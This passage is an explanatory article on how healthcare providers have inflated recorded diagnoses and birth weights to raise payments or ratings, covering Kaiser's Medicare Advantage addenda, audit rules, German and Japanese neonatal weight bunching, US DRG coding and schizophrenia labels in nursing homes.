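| Reason for visit | Diagnosis added | Delay | What other records allegedly showed | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | Hardening of the aorta | 4 months | The X-ray that showed it took place after the visit | $2,920 |
| Blood pressure check | Prostate cancer, with two other conditions | 6 months | The patient had had prostate cancer in the past | $7,283 for all three |
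| Shortness of breath | Severe obesity, among others | 8 to 9 months | Body mass index was 31, and the diagnosis requires at least 35 | $13,925 for four conditions |
| Infected ear lobe | Past heart attack | Almost a year | Notes from 2008 recorded a heart attack | $329 |

If these details are right, the obesity code was false and the cancer code presented a past disease as current. The heart attack was probably real, but it had no bearing on an infected ear. The hardened aorta was probably real too, but the X-ray had not yet been taken, so the doctor could not have considered it.

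### Aortic atherosclerosis and cachexia

About 100,000 of the added diagnoses were for aortic atherosclerosis, or hardening of the aorta. The department alleged that managers in Northern California told radiologists to note any calcium in the aorta, searched the radiology reports for that wording, and queried the patients' doctors. Doctors in the region added the diagnosis by addendum 67 times in 2010 and about 10,500 times in 2012. The share of Kaiser's Medicare Advantage patients in California with the diagnosis rose from about 2% before the campaign, roughly the same as in traditional Medicare, to more than 40% by 2018.

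Patients' arteries cannot have deteriorated that quickly, but many of the new codes may still have been accurate. One Kaiser doctor called the condition "nearly ubiquitous" at that age and said it rarely mattered to a patient's care. Kaiser had been enrolling everyone with the diagnosis in a programme to prevent heart attacks and strokes. When doctors worried about the extra work, managers allegedly ended the automatic enrolment but kept pressing for the diagnosis. If they did, Kaiser sought payment for the condition while dropping the follow-up care that might have justified the payment.

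The evidence on cachexia, a wasting syndrome, points more clearly to false entries. Doctors in Northern California, where Kaiser ran a campaign to find cachexia, added the diagnosis by addendum more than 120 times as often as doctors in Southern California and Colorado, which had no such campaign. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain that gap. Kaiser's own reviewers allegedly found that when doctors added cachexia after a query, the documentation was missing or contradicted the definition over 90% of the time.

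### Pressure and internal warnings

A doctor who agreed with a query could answer it in under a minute, but in Northern California a doctor who disagreed had to justify the refusal in writing and have it reviewed by colleagues who had never seen the patient. The department also alleged that Kaiser ranked doctors and facilities, and that one facility paid a bonus to doctors who addressed more than 90% of the data-mining suggestions. A doctor could "address" a suggestion by rejecting it, so the bonus did not directly reward false entries, but accepting was much less work.

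Osinek told executives in 2011 that more than half of the doctors she dealt with felt forced to add diagnoses they had not considered. Kaiser's compliance office repeatedly found addenda that the original notes did not support. In 2015 the Northern California medical group reviewed over 27,000 addendum records and found errors in about 75%. A second review in 2016 found errors in about 60%.

These reviews targeted addenda, and many of the errors were procedural, such as writing the addendum more than a month late, so they do not show that most of the patients lacked the disease. But the 2016 review found hundreds of cases in which the visit note contradicted the added diagnosis. Kaiser eventually deleted more than 10,000 of the Colorado diagnoses and Medicare took back the money, but the department alleged that Kaiser left similar diagnoses in place elsewhere.

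### Kaiser's reply and the settlement

Kaiser said the case was about how to interpret Medicare's requirements, not the quality of its care, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Kaiser affiliates will pay $556M to settle a lawsuit alleging Medicare fraud*. Kaiser had earlier asked the court to dismiss the government's original complaint. The Department of Justice's *Intervenor's Response to Motion to Dismiss* (2022) opposed the request, arguing that the contracts, regulations and coding guidelines contain no "addenda exception", and the judge granted the request only in part. Kaiser's argument about interpretation is somewhat persuasive for true diagnoses that had little to do with the visit, but it is weak for a code for severe obesity in a patient whose recorded measurements ruled it out.

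Kaiser's insurers and medical groups agreed to pay $556 million plus interest without admitting wrongdoing. The Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes the claims as allegations only, with "no determination of liability". The settlement agreement, which the department published, designates half of the sum, $278 million, as restitution. Osinek and Taylor receive $95 million between them.

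The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims compared Kaiser's settlement with the $172 million that the insurer Cigna paid in 2023 (*Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million*). In August 2026, a Florida medical provider owned by Humana agreed to pay nearly as much as Kaiser (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*). The Department of Justice said the provider had made up diagnosis codes.

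The size of the Kaiser settlement is weak evidence of who was right. The False Claims Act allows triple damages and a penalty for each false claim, so a company facing a case over $1 billion in payments might pay hundreds of millions to settle even if it expected to win.

### How a federal chart audit works

CMS's own chart audit is called risk adjustment data validation, or RADV. It has four main steps.

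1. CMS selects an insurer's contract and a sample of its members whose diagnoses raised the payment.
2. It asks the insurer for medical records to support each payment category. The insurer chooses which records to send.
3. Coders check that a record comes from a face-to-face visit with an eligible provider in the right year, and that it supports the diagnosis. One valid record is enough.
4. If no record supports a category, CMS removes it, recalculates the risk score and asks for the difference back. The insurer can appeal.

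The amount an insurer repays depends on whether CMS extrapolates, applying the sample's error rate to the whole contract. Suppose CMS audits 200 of an insurer's 50,000 members and finds that it overpaid $40,000 for them, or $200 each. The insurer would repay $40,000 without extrapolation, but with it the bill could approach $10 million, less an allowance for sampling error.

The inspector general of the US health department runs similar audits, and the error rates depend heavily on how the auditors choose cases. For a 2021 report on a Humana contract, they checked all 1,525 payment categories of 200 members and could not validate 203 of them, or 13%. They also found 15 categories that Humana could have reported but had not. For another 2021 report, on an Anthem plan, they checked only groups of diagnoses that are often wrong, and the records failed to support the diagnosis in 123 of 203 cases,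 or 61%. Because of this selection, Anthem's records were not necessarily worse than Humana's.

More recent audits of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

For payment year 2020, CMS is using predictive models to select members whose diagnoses seem most likely to be unsupported. Auditors should find more errors per chart this way. But the error rate among those members will not represent the insurer's whole membership, so CMS could not fairly extrapolate it to members who were not selected.

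### Whether an audit would catch an addendum

For the patient with the cough, an auditor would receive a doctor's note from a face-to-face visit in the right year, with an addendum that names aortic atherosclerosis. An auditor who checked only whether the note contained the diagnosis would pass the code, because someone had changed the chart to match the code.

A time limit on addenda would exclude some of these entries. Kaiser's 2015 policy gave "under 90 days" as an example of what CMS had considered timely. A strict 90-day limit would have excluded about 150,000 of Kaiser's added diagnoses and left roughly 350,000. It would also have excluded honest late corrections, and an insurer could get around it by sending queries sooner.

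An auditor can learn more from edit timestamps, which show when the doctor wrote each part of the note. An auditor who also has the staff messages can see whether a query came just before. The department used such data to look for patterns across all the addenda. Kaiser's doctors added nearly three times as many diagnoses in December as in January. More than half of December's additions were to visits over 90 days old, compared with 13% of January's. The most likely explanation is the annual payment deadline, because ordinary forgetfulness would not vary this way with the time of year. But timestamps cannot show whether a patient has a disease, and an insurer answering an audit has little reason to include the query that prompted an entry.

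Evidence of treatment helps auditors check diagnoses of diseases that need specific care. The chart of someone with active cancer should show appointments, scans or medicines. For other conditions, the treatment may be for something else. The addendum for the patient with the cough mentioned his blood pressure medicines, which he might have taken even if his aorta was healthy. A lack of treatment is also ambiguous, because some real conditions need none.

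The rest of the patient's record can be the best check. In one case the department described, an orthopaedic physician assistant saw an obese patient about knee pain and later added malnutrition to the note. The patient's primary care doctor had documented that the patient was not malnourished. An auditor who received only the note about the knee would have missed the contradiction. Under the federal procedure, the insurer chooses which records to send.

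### The FFS adjuster

Insurers have a separate objection that applies even when an auditor is right that a code is false. CMS prices each diagnosis using records from traditional Medicare (fee-for-service, or FFS), which also contain unsupported codes, and CMS does not remove them first.

Suppose that eight of 100 patients in traditional Medicare have diabetes, and that doctors have recorded it for those eight and for two others who don't have it. A patient with diabetes costs $12,000 a year and anyone else costs $8,000. The ten patients with the code cost $11,200 on average, so the model assigns the code a value of $3,200, although diabetes adds $4,000.

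An insurer then covers an identical group with the same ten codes. It receives an extra $32,000 for them, which is what the eight real cases cost. If an auditor removes the two false codes and takes back $6,400, the insurer is left with less than those eight cases cost. Insurers therefore want CMS to subtract the error rate of traditional Medicare before it demands repayment. This allowance is called the FFS adjuster, and CMS said in 2012 that it would apply one.

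The arithmetic is sound, but it ignores the diagnoses missing from traditional Medicare's records. Those gaps lead to overpayment, as in the earlier diabetes example. An adjuster that counted only false codes would correct the error that hurts insurers and leave the one that benefits them. Insurers must also certify that the data they submit are accurate, which is hard to reconcile with an allowance for false codes.

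CMS proposed dropping the adjuster in 2018, with a study to support the change. Its 2023 final rule dropped the adjuster, but CMS had by then abandoned the study and relied on legal arguments instead, according to Mondaq's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications*. CMS now argued that the requirement for payments to be "actuarially equivalent" to traditional Medicare applies when it designs the payment model, but not when it audits. The rule allowed extrapolation for payment years from 2018 onwards.

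### The 2025 ruling and the appeal

Humana sued, and on 25 September 2025 Texas federal judge Reed O'Connor vacated the rule. Health Law Advisor's *Texas Court Strikes Down CMS's RADV Rule* explains that he objected because CMS had changed its reasons without letting the public respond to the new ones. He also found that the mistake mattered, because insurers had relied on the earlier policy from 2018 to 2023 and could face large unforeseen costs. Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits* (2025) notes that he did not address the substance of the rule. The ruling leaves open whether a fair audit needs an FFS adjuster.

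CMS had already begun auditing payment year 2018 in November 2024 and payment year 2019 in 2025, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The inspector general had completed some audits that used extrapolation, so any insurer that had repaid an extrapolated amount had done so under a rule that was no longer in force. Auditors can still check charts, but the ruling makes it uncertain whether CMS can recover more than the overpayments it finds in the sample.

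The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit in November 2025 and filed its main brief in March 2026. A group of economists and health policy scholars filed a brief supporting the government. Humana replied on 20 May 2026, and the insurers' trade association AHIP filed a brief a week later, according to the docket in Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*. As of early June 2026, the docket showed no decision.

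## Birth weights and hospital payment groups

A birth weight is even harder to audit than a diagnosis. Newborns usually lose about a tenth of their weight in the first few days, so weighing the baby again a week later can't confirm what the midwife recorded. In Germany, a difference of a few grams in the recorded weight can be worth more than €15,000 to the hospital.

### One price for each type of admission

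The hospital is paid according to the baby's diagnosis-related group (DRG). Medicare also pays hospitals by DRG. Each of the several hundred groups has a fixed price per admission, largely regardless of how long the patient stays, and the hospital keeps whatever it doesn't spend. Medicare used to reimburse hospitals for what they spent, and German hospitals used to charge for newborn care by the day, so hospitals had little reason to send patients home sooner.

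In Medicare's formula, a group's weight is the average cost of its admissions divided by the average cost of all admissions. In 1990 the weights ranged from 0.12 for false labour to 13.46 for respiratory illness with a tracheostomy, an opening cut into the windpipe, according to *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control* (Dafny and Dranove, 2006). Hospitals cannot set these weights, but they decide which group each patient goes into, partly through the complications they record.

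In 1981, before Medicare adopted the system, the American physician Donald Simborg warned in the New England Journal of Medicine of the "DRG creep" that Carter and colleagues later tried to measure. He meant that a hospital would deliberately shift its reported mix of patients to raise its payments. Creep is hard to prove because doctors can honestly disagree about which diagnosis best explains a hospital stay. A scale leaves much less room for disagreement, so birth weights provide a cleaner test.

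### Germany's eight thresholds

Germany began paying for newborn care by DRG in 2003. The payment depends heavily on birth weight, although surgery, long periods on a ventilator, severe complications and early death also affect it. In *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (2015), Jürges and Köberlein studied official statistics on about 10 million births from 1996 to 2010, which record each birth weight to the gram.

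The table shows how much more a hospital received in 2010 for a surviving baby recorded just below each threshold than for one recorded at or just above it. It also gives the study's estimates of how many babies hospitals wrongly recorded below the threshold from 2003 to 2010, and what they earned from doing so.

| Threshold | Extra payment per baby, 2010 | Babies moved below it | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
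| 600 g | €463 | 250 | €0.9 million |
| 750 g | €16,080 | 665 | €6.8 million |
| 875 g | €17,555 | 114 | €1.5 million |
| 1,000 g | €11,910 | 1,941 | €20.8 million |
| 1,250 g | €6,870 | 1,160 | €9.0 million |
| 1,500 g | €13,357 | 3,908 | €45.7 million |
| 2,000 g | €9,768 | 3,051 | €26.1 million |
| 2,500 g | €2,972 | 1,044 | €3.2 million |

The total is about 12,100 babies, or 3% of those born under 2,500 grams, and €114 million. The yearly number of babies grew from 562 in 2003, when hospitals could still choose whether to join the system, to 2,012 in 2010.

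The 875-gram threshold has the biggest price step, but the share of nearby babies recorded below it hardly changed after 2003. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that staff may not have remembered this threshold. They would have known 1,000 and 1,500 grams, because doctors already use those weights to define "extremely low" and "very low" birth weight.

These entries can also cost other hospitals money. A baby of 1,510 grams is one of the more expensive babies in its own group but would be one of the cheapest in the next lighter group, so moving it to that group lowers the average cost of both. Germany bases its prices on average costs in a sample of hospitals. If those hospitals also record babies as lighter than they are, a hospital that records weights honestly may receive a little less for babies in either group.

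### How to count a bunch

To estimate how many entries are wrong, researchers compare the number of babies recorded at each weight with the number they would expect if the threshold did not matter. Suppose a smooth curve fitted to the birth weights on both sides of 1,500 grams predicts 98 babies in the 20 grams below the threshold and 102 in the 20 grams above, but the recorded counts differ.

| | 1,480 to 1,499 g | 1,500 to 1,519 g |
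|---|---|---|
| Expected babies | 98 | 102 |
| Recorded babies | 158 | 42 |
| Difference | 60 too many | 60 too few |

If nothing else explains the cluster of records below the threshold, staff recorded 60 of the 102 babies who belonged above it (59%) as being below it. These false records make up 38% of the 158 below the threshold, but the calculation does not show which ones they are.

Jürges and Köberlein fitted a curve of this kind for every year and counted the excess in the 30 grams below each threshold. The real bunching could be more extreme than in the invented example. In 2008, German hospitals recorded 742 babies between 1,480 and 1,499 grams and only 65 between 1,500 and 1,519. The shifted weights seem to have come from a wider range than the narrow band in which they were recorded, so some entries were probably wrong by more than a few grams. Researchers have used similar comparisons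 to study drug quantities in federal sentencing.

### Rounding and early delivery

Midwives often round weights to the nearest 50 or 100 grams, and most of the payment thresholds are round numbers. Rounding 1,490 grams to 1,500 moves a baby into a lower-paying group, so rounding alone puts too many babies at the threshold and too few below it. As hospitals switched to digital scales and rounded less, the share of babies near each threshold who were recorded below it should have risen towards half, which could look like upcoding.

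Rounding is very unlikely to explain most of the excess of babies recorded just below the payment thresholds. Jürges and Köberlein looked at 700, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,700 grams, where the payment does not change. About 40% of nearby babies were below those weights throughout the period, with no visible change in 2003. At the payment thresholds of 1,000, 1,250 and 1,500 grams, the share reached 80% to 90%, far more than better scales could explain. The excess remained when the researchers left out babies recorded at exactly the threshold weight. They found no similar change among stillborn babies, whose weight does not affect the payment.

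Before 2003, hospitals still charged by the day, but recorded birth weights already bunched slightly just below 1,000 and 1,500 grams. Hospitals were also reporting results for quality surveys by then, and moving a heavier baby into a lighter group could improve that group's survival rate. Payment by DRG made the bunches much larger, but some staff may have had this other reason to record a lower weight.

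Early delivery is unlikely to explain the German excess, nearly all of which was within 20 grams of a threshold. Delivering a baby a few days sooner might bring its true weight below the threshold without any false entry. But doctors cannot predict a birth weight to within 20 grams, so early deliveries would have spread the extra babies over a much wider range.

Jürges and Köberlein considered paying hospitals by gestational age, the length of the pregnancy, instead of birth weight. Doctors record gestational age long before the birth and cannot easily alter it afterwards. But they warned that this would give hospitals a reason not to stop an early labour, which could harm the baby. A payment that rose smoothly as birth weight fell would remove the large jumps between payment groups, but hospitals would then gain a little from understating any baby's weight.

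### Which babies hospitals moved

Jürges and Köberlein used German hospital quality records from 2006 to 2011 to compare babies on either side of the thresholds. The records include gestational age, early deaths and the Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition.

Babies with critically low Apgar scores, and those who died within a week, were less likely to be among the babies recorded just below a threshold. The payment rules may explain this, because understating these babies' weights would often have brought the hospital no extra money. If a baby died within four days, the hospital received a flat €3,037 whatever the recorded weight. Among babies under 2,800 grams, 56% of those with a critically low score five minutes after birth died within a week, compared with 0.3% of the others.

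At most thresholds, babies recorded just above the line had a higher gestational age than their weight would suggest, by about two to four days at several of them. This implies that staff tended to move less mature babies below the line, and these babies usually need longer and more expensive care. A hospital interested only in revenue would not make that distinction, because it has to pay for the baby's care whatever weight is recorded. Jürges and Köberlein think staff found a false weight easier to justify when the normal payment seemed too low for the care the baby would need.

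That explanation is plausible, but where the babies were born may also account for some of the difference. Doctors send women who are likely to deliver very early to specialist centres, which also have the most to gain from recording a lower weight. Estimated upcoding was 25 percentage points higher when a specialist in newborn care was present before the birth. Many of the babies accurately recorded above the thresholds may therefore have been born in ordinary maternity hospitals, where small babies may have been more mature. Among births with a specialist present, the differences in survival were smaller but did not disappear.

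The false weights do not seem to have changed the babies' care. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann examined all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found no difference in the quantity or quality of care below the payment thresholds.

### Longer intensive care in Japan

Hospitals in Japan can charge for more days of neonatal intensive care when a baby's birth weight is lower, at about ¥85,000 ($940) a day. The limit is 21 days for a baby of 1,500 grams or more, 60 days for one between 1,000 and 1,499 grams, and 90 days for one under 1,000 grams. Changing a recorded weight from 1,500 grams or more to just below 1,500 can bring in up to ¥3.3 million more, but only if the baby stays in intensive care for the extra 39 days.

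Shigeoka and Fushimi (2014), in *Supplier-induced demand for newborn treatment*, studied the effects of a new payment system that hospitals adopted at different times. The system replaced separate fees for many services with a fixed daily rate but still paid separately for each day of neonatal intensive care, making that care relatively more profitable. They used insurance claims for about 13,400 babies under 2,000 grams, born between 2004 and 2008 in 187 hospitals with neonatal intensive care.

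After hospitals adopted the system, recorded birth weights clustered clearly just below 1,000 and 1,500 grams. Hospitals without neonatal intensive care showed no such clustering. The clusters were smaller than those in Germany, though. National records for 2005 list 181 babies between 1,490 and 1,499 grams and 104 between 1,500 and 1,509.

Doctors told the researchers that staff could weigh a baby several times and report the lowest result, which might take off 10 or 20 grams. Each reading would be genuine, but choosing the one that paid most would make the record misleading. Some doctors may have done this to secure more intensive care for a sick baby. Revenue is a more likely motive, because the increase came after the payment change and the babies' needs had not changed, but the claims data cannot confirm this.

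Babies under 1,500 grams also spent almost five more days (about 10%) in intensive care, but their total time in hospital did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The study found no improvement in survival, but so few babies died that it could have missed an improvement. Early delivery probably doesn't explain the bunches here either, because the researchers saw no increase in emergency caesareans and little sign that the babies were less mature.

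### The 1988 price change in the United States

Diagnoses lack the exact thresholds that make bunching visible, so researchers need another way to separate changes in records from changes in care. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Dafny (2005) used a 1988 revision of Medicare's prices to do this.

Many conditions had a pair of DRGs. Patients under 70 went into the lower-paying group unless they had complications, while everyone aged 70 or over went into the higher-paying one. A hospital received the higher payment for a 75-year-old with an irregular heartbeat even if nothing else was wrong. Medicare then found that age made little difference to costs and dropped the rule, so this patient now needed a recorded complication to stay in the higher-paying group.

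Medicare also recalculated the prices. According to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), they rose by an average of 11% for the groups with complications and fell by 6% for the groups without. Dafny and Dranove calculate that this widened the price gap between the two groups by about $550 for a typical admission. These prices changed because the sorting rule changed. Prices usually change because the cost of care has changed, which makes it hard to tell whether hospitals are responding to the price or the cost.

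Dafny compared Medicare admissions before and after the revision, which affected 43% of them. Hospitals placed more patients in the groups with complications, especially where the price gap had grown most, and received an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. Apart from elective diagnoses, she found little sign that hospitals also changed whom they treated, or how, by admitting more patients with the better-paid conditions, keeping them longer or operating on them more often. NBER adds that hospitals spent the extra money on patients generally, including those whose treatment had not risen in price.

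This is strong evidence that hospitals changed their coding much more than their care, but it does not show that the new codes were false. Before 1988, hospitals earned nothing extra in these pairs for recording a complication in a patient aged 70 or over, so some of the increase could be complications that earlier charts had left out. Dafny and Dranove count this fuller recording as upcoding too.

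### For-profit hospitals and later coding

For-profit hospitals responded most strongly to the 1988 change. Silverman and Skinner, in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, found a similar difference in Medicare patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections. Hospitals received about $2,000 more for patients in the most expensive group. From 1989 to 1996, the share of these patients in that group rose by 10 percentage points in hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 points in those that stayed for-profit, and 37 in those that converted to for-profit.

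Patients' infections are unlikely to have changed that much when a hospital changed hands. Use of the expensive code fell significantly after 1996, following lawsuits and bad publicity. This suggests that hospitals had considerable discretion over the code, though some may have become too cautious and stopped using it for patients who qualified. There was some evidence that non-profit hospitals upcoded almost as much as for-profit ones in areas where for-profit hospitals were common.

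For-profit management companies may have sought out hospitals that coded cautiously. Dafny and Dranove calculated how much more each hospital could earn from Medicare by recording complications for every patient in the paired groups. For the median hospital, this potential gain rose from about 1.3% of Medicare revenue in 1987 to 6.3% in 1988. Over the next four years, about 3.3% of independent hospitals joined for-profit chains, mostly by hiring them as managers. The fifth of hospitals with the most to gain were 2.4 percentage points more likely to join than the fifth with the least. This difference did not appear before the price change or after 1992, when the government was investigating healthcare fraud more aggressively. After joining, hospitals increased their upcoding more than similar hospitals that stayed independent.

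Hospitals continued to code more discharges as severe in the 2010s. In the five-state study by Crespin and colleagues, discharges in the highest-severity groups grew by 41%. They estimated that the increase would have been only 13% if coding had not changed, according to the abstract quoted in Angry Bear's *Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Payment Growth*. Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue?* reports that the difference was worth $14.6 billion in 2019, including $4.6 billion from Medicare and $5.8 billion from private plans. Like the estimate for 1988, that figure includes payments for any true complications that hospitals had previously left out, and it predates the spread of AI software that drafts notes and suggests codes.

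## Schizophrenia diagnoses in nursing homes

The public ratings of American nursing homes depend partly on how many residents receive antipsychotic drugs. The calculation leaves out residents diagnosed with schizophrenia, so a schizophrenia diagnosis can improve a home's rating.

Antipsychotics treat schizophrenia and similar disorders, but nursing homes also give them to people with dementia who are agitated or aggressive. The drugs can sedate a resident, which may suit a home that is short of staff. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved them for dementia and gives them its most serious warning, because they raise the risk of death in elderly patients with dementia. In July 2012 CMS, which runs Medicare and regulates nursing homes, began publishing the percentage of residents in each home who receive antipsychotics. In 2015 it added this percentage to its five-star ratings.

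CMS leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, for whom the drugs may be appropriate. Otherwise a home that took in many people with schizophrenia would look worse for treating them. But the homes themselves report both the drugs and the diagnoses, in regular resident assessments called the Minimum Data Set. Schizophrenia on these forms includes schizoaffective disorder, a related illness that also affects mood.

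### How an exclusion lowers the rate

A hypothetical nursing home has 100 long-stay residents. None has a schizophrenia diagnosis, and 20 receive antipsychotics. The table compares what happens if staff add the diagnosis to the records of eight of those 20 with what happens if the same eight stop taking the drugs.

| | Residents counted | Counted residents on antipsychotics | Published rate | Residents actually on antipsychotics |
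|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| Eight gain the diagnosis | 92 | 12 | 13% | 20 |
| Eight stop the drugs | 100 | 12 | 12% | 12 |

A schizophrenia diagnosis lowers a nursing home's antipsychotic rate almost as much as stopping the drugs, even if the diagnosis is false. Scottish family practices could similarly raise their scores by declaring patients unsuitable for a target. The home gains only if the diagnosed resident takes antipsychotics. Diagnosing someone who doesn't would leave 20 of the 99 residents still counted on the drugs, which raises the rate slightly.

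### What inspectors heard in 40 homes

The most direct evidence of misreporting comes from *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). It reviewed reports of 40 CMS inspections from 2018 to 2021, in which inspectors read charts and interviewed staff, residents and families.

Some staff described the practice openly. One director of nursing said that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures". In another home, staff began adding the diagnosis after noticing how many residents took antipsychotics, and the reported rate of antipsychotic use fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years. If nobody in a home of 100 stopped taking the drugs, staff would have to diagnose about 79 of the 80 residents taking them to lower the rate from 80% to 5%.

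Software in some homes flagged residents who had an antipsychotic prescription but no schizophrenia diagnosis. A nurse practitioner added the diagnosis to dozens of charts in one day. Other homes sent CMS revisions to old assessments and blamed data entry errors, but inspectors concluded the original assessments had been accurate. At two homes, company officials told staff to diagnose schizophrenia in residents on antipsychotics who had any of more than 200 other conditions, including alcoholism, epilepsy and coma.

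Pharmacy reviews gave clinicians another motive besides ratings. A pharmacist must review each resident's medicines at least once a month and question any antipsychotic that lacks a good reason. One medical director called schizoaffective disorder "a wastebasket diagnosis" that satisfied the pharmacy. Some clinicians may have sincerely believed the resident needed the drug. PALTmed's *Joint Summary Statement*, which several medical and nursing home associations support, tells clinicians not to add diagnostic labels to justify a medicine. It also accepts that some people with dementia need antipsychotics when their behaviour is dangerous and other approaches have failed. CMS's measure counts these patients too, so treating them appropriately still worsens a home's rate.

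Staff admissions are strong evidence about the homes concerned, but they cannot show how common the practice is, because the inspector general chose the 40 reports partly for their findings of improper diagnoses.

### Diagnoses without a matching claim

HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses to Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs* looked for the problem nationally. It compared the homes' assessments of residents in 2018 with two years of Medicare claims, which doctors and hospitals submit when they treat someone. Homes had reported schizophrenia in 98,227 residents, and more than 29,000 of them (30%) had no claim that mentioned it, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy. Of the residents without such a claim, 71% had received antipsychotics. For the rest, a false diagnosis would probably not have helped the home's antipsychotic rate, so carelessness or a real illness seems a better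 explanation.

AAPC's *Keep Working to Get Drug Use Under Control* notes that the mismatches were also more common in certain homes, with 52 showing differences of 20% or more.

Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, studied about 239,000 residents in 2018 and 2019. They checked each quarter's assessments against claims from the preceding year, and only 54.8% of the schizophrenia entries had a matching claim. The shorter search period probably explains part of the difference from the inspector general's figure. In 16% of the cases where both sources showed antipsychotic use, only the home's assessment listed a condition that excludes residents from CMS's antipsychotic measure. If CMS had required a matching claim, the measure would have counted about a quarter more of this drug use.

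A missing claim does not prove that a diagnosis is false, because someone with schizophrenia may have incomplete records and get no care for it beyond medication. Data on visits in Medicare Advantage are also incomplete, and Chen and Grabowski found fewer matches among its members. They also found fewer matches among residents with dementia, which is harder to explain by missing data. The comparison can also miss false diagnoses. If a home's medical director invents a diagnosis and bills Medicare for treating it, the claim will match the assessment.

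### The trend, and who received the label

Shubing Cai and colleagues followed nearly 3 million long-stay residents with dementia from 2011 to 2017. Psychiatric News (2021) reports that the share with a schizophrenia code rose from 4.98% to 7.21% among White residents and from 9.16% to 12.78% among Black residents. Tumolo, in *Schizophrenia Codes for Nursing Home Patients With Dementia Grew*, reports that the researchers estimated an increase of 1.9 percentage points for White residents and an increase 1.3 points larger for Black residents. The increase was larger for Black residents even within the same home, so differences between homes cannot fully explain the gap. But the codes alone are not enough to tell whether staff were quicker to mislabel Black residents or whether more of them had the illness.

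A later study seems to contradict this. Brown University School of Public Health's *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* (2024) describes research led by Theresa Shireman on residents with dementia in 13,000 homes from 2009 to 2018. The share with an excluded diagnosis rose only from 2.2% to a peak of 2.9%. It was higher in for-profit homes and fell in non-profit ones. Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* reports that neither the 2012 policy nor the 2015 rating change was associated with an increase in new excluded diagnoses. Shireman thinks nurses and prescribers largely avoided the drugs because they knew the risks.

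The two results differ less than they appear to. Shireman's team focused on new diagnoses and checked whether residents had the condition before they entered, which probably explains the lower percentages. The rise from 2.2% to 2.9% is an increase of about a third, compared with increases of 40% to 45% in Cai's figures. Shireman's team also tested for a change in trend when a policy began, a method that could miss a practice companies adopted gradually. The national average could also stay low despite heavy misreporting in a few homes.

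Shireman's claim that much of the decline in antipsychotic use was real has better support. Reported use fell from 23.9% in 2011 to 14.1% in 2020. Even if all the additional schizophrenia codes in Cai's study were false, and everyone who received one took antipsychotics, removing those people would have lowered the 2011 rate only to about 22%. Some of the remaining decline may be due to unreported drugs, since homes' assessments missed about 12% of the antipsychotic use that Chen and Grabowski found in claims. *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration* found that fewer residents with dementia in its sample started antipsychotics after 2012. That is consistent with a real change in care, though the number of homes in the sample also fell.

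### Testing the innocent explanations

Late recognition is one possible explanation. Schizophrenia usually appears between the ages of 16 and 30, according to guidance from CMS, and rarely begins in old age, so an honest new diagnosis at 80 would usually mean that an old illness had been recorded late. *Convergence of Clinical Staff Ratings and Research Ratings* studied residents of New York City nursing homes who had once been long-stay patients in state psychiatric hospitals, and whose interviews and medical histories confirmed schizophrenia. Relatives or old records can often support the diagnosis for people like these, but in some of the inspected homes they contradicted it. A psychiatrist who had known one resident for years said the resident did not have schizophrenia.

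Clinicians may also mistake dementia for schizophrenia, since both can cause delusions and hallucinations. CMS found in its 2022 pilot audits that some residents' recorded behaviour was related to dementia. Such a mistake is still misreporting, even though nobody intended to deceive. But confusion can't explain a nurse practitioner diagnosing dozens of residents on antipsychotics with schizophrenia in a day, or staff rewriting assessments they had already submitted.

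Changes in who enters nursing homes could raise the number of true diagnoses. Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship Between Dementia, Race, and Schizophrenia Labeling in Nursing Homes*, found that schizophrenia reporting rose by 12.3% among residents with dementia and 9.3% among those without it between 2011 and 2015. An influx of people with mental illness might explain the increase in both groups. The rating might also explain it, because the measure counts antipsychotic use whether or not the resident has dementia. However, people who arrive with an established psychiatric illness should usually have earlier claims for it, so a change in residents may account for part of the national trend but poorly explains the entries without a matching claim.

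### What a false diagnosis does to later care

Once a chart lists schizophrenia, clinicians may stop looking for another cause of a resident's symptoms. HHS OIG found that homes sometimes attributed infections and other urgent problems to schizophrenia before assessing them properly. For one 85-year-old, nobody had ordered laboratory tests to rule out a sudden illness. A psychiatric physician assistant later concluded that such an illness was the more likely cause of the resident's symptoms.

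Residents with dementia also missed treatment for it, including non-drug approaches. The schizophrenia diagnosis made their antipsychotic prescriptions look appropriate to the pharmacist, who might otherwise have recommended a change. Conflicting notes made care harder to coordinate. One doctor repeatedly added schizophrenia to a 71-year-old resident's record, while the resident's psychiatrist kept writing that the diagnosis was wrong.

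Families often could not correct the error because nobody had told them about the diagnosis. The court-appointed guardian of one 78-year-old woman learned of her diagnosis from inspectors. Another physician assistant warned that once residents have the label, it "follows them around forever", including to hospitals and other homes that have no reason to doubt it.

### The audits that began in 2023

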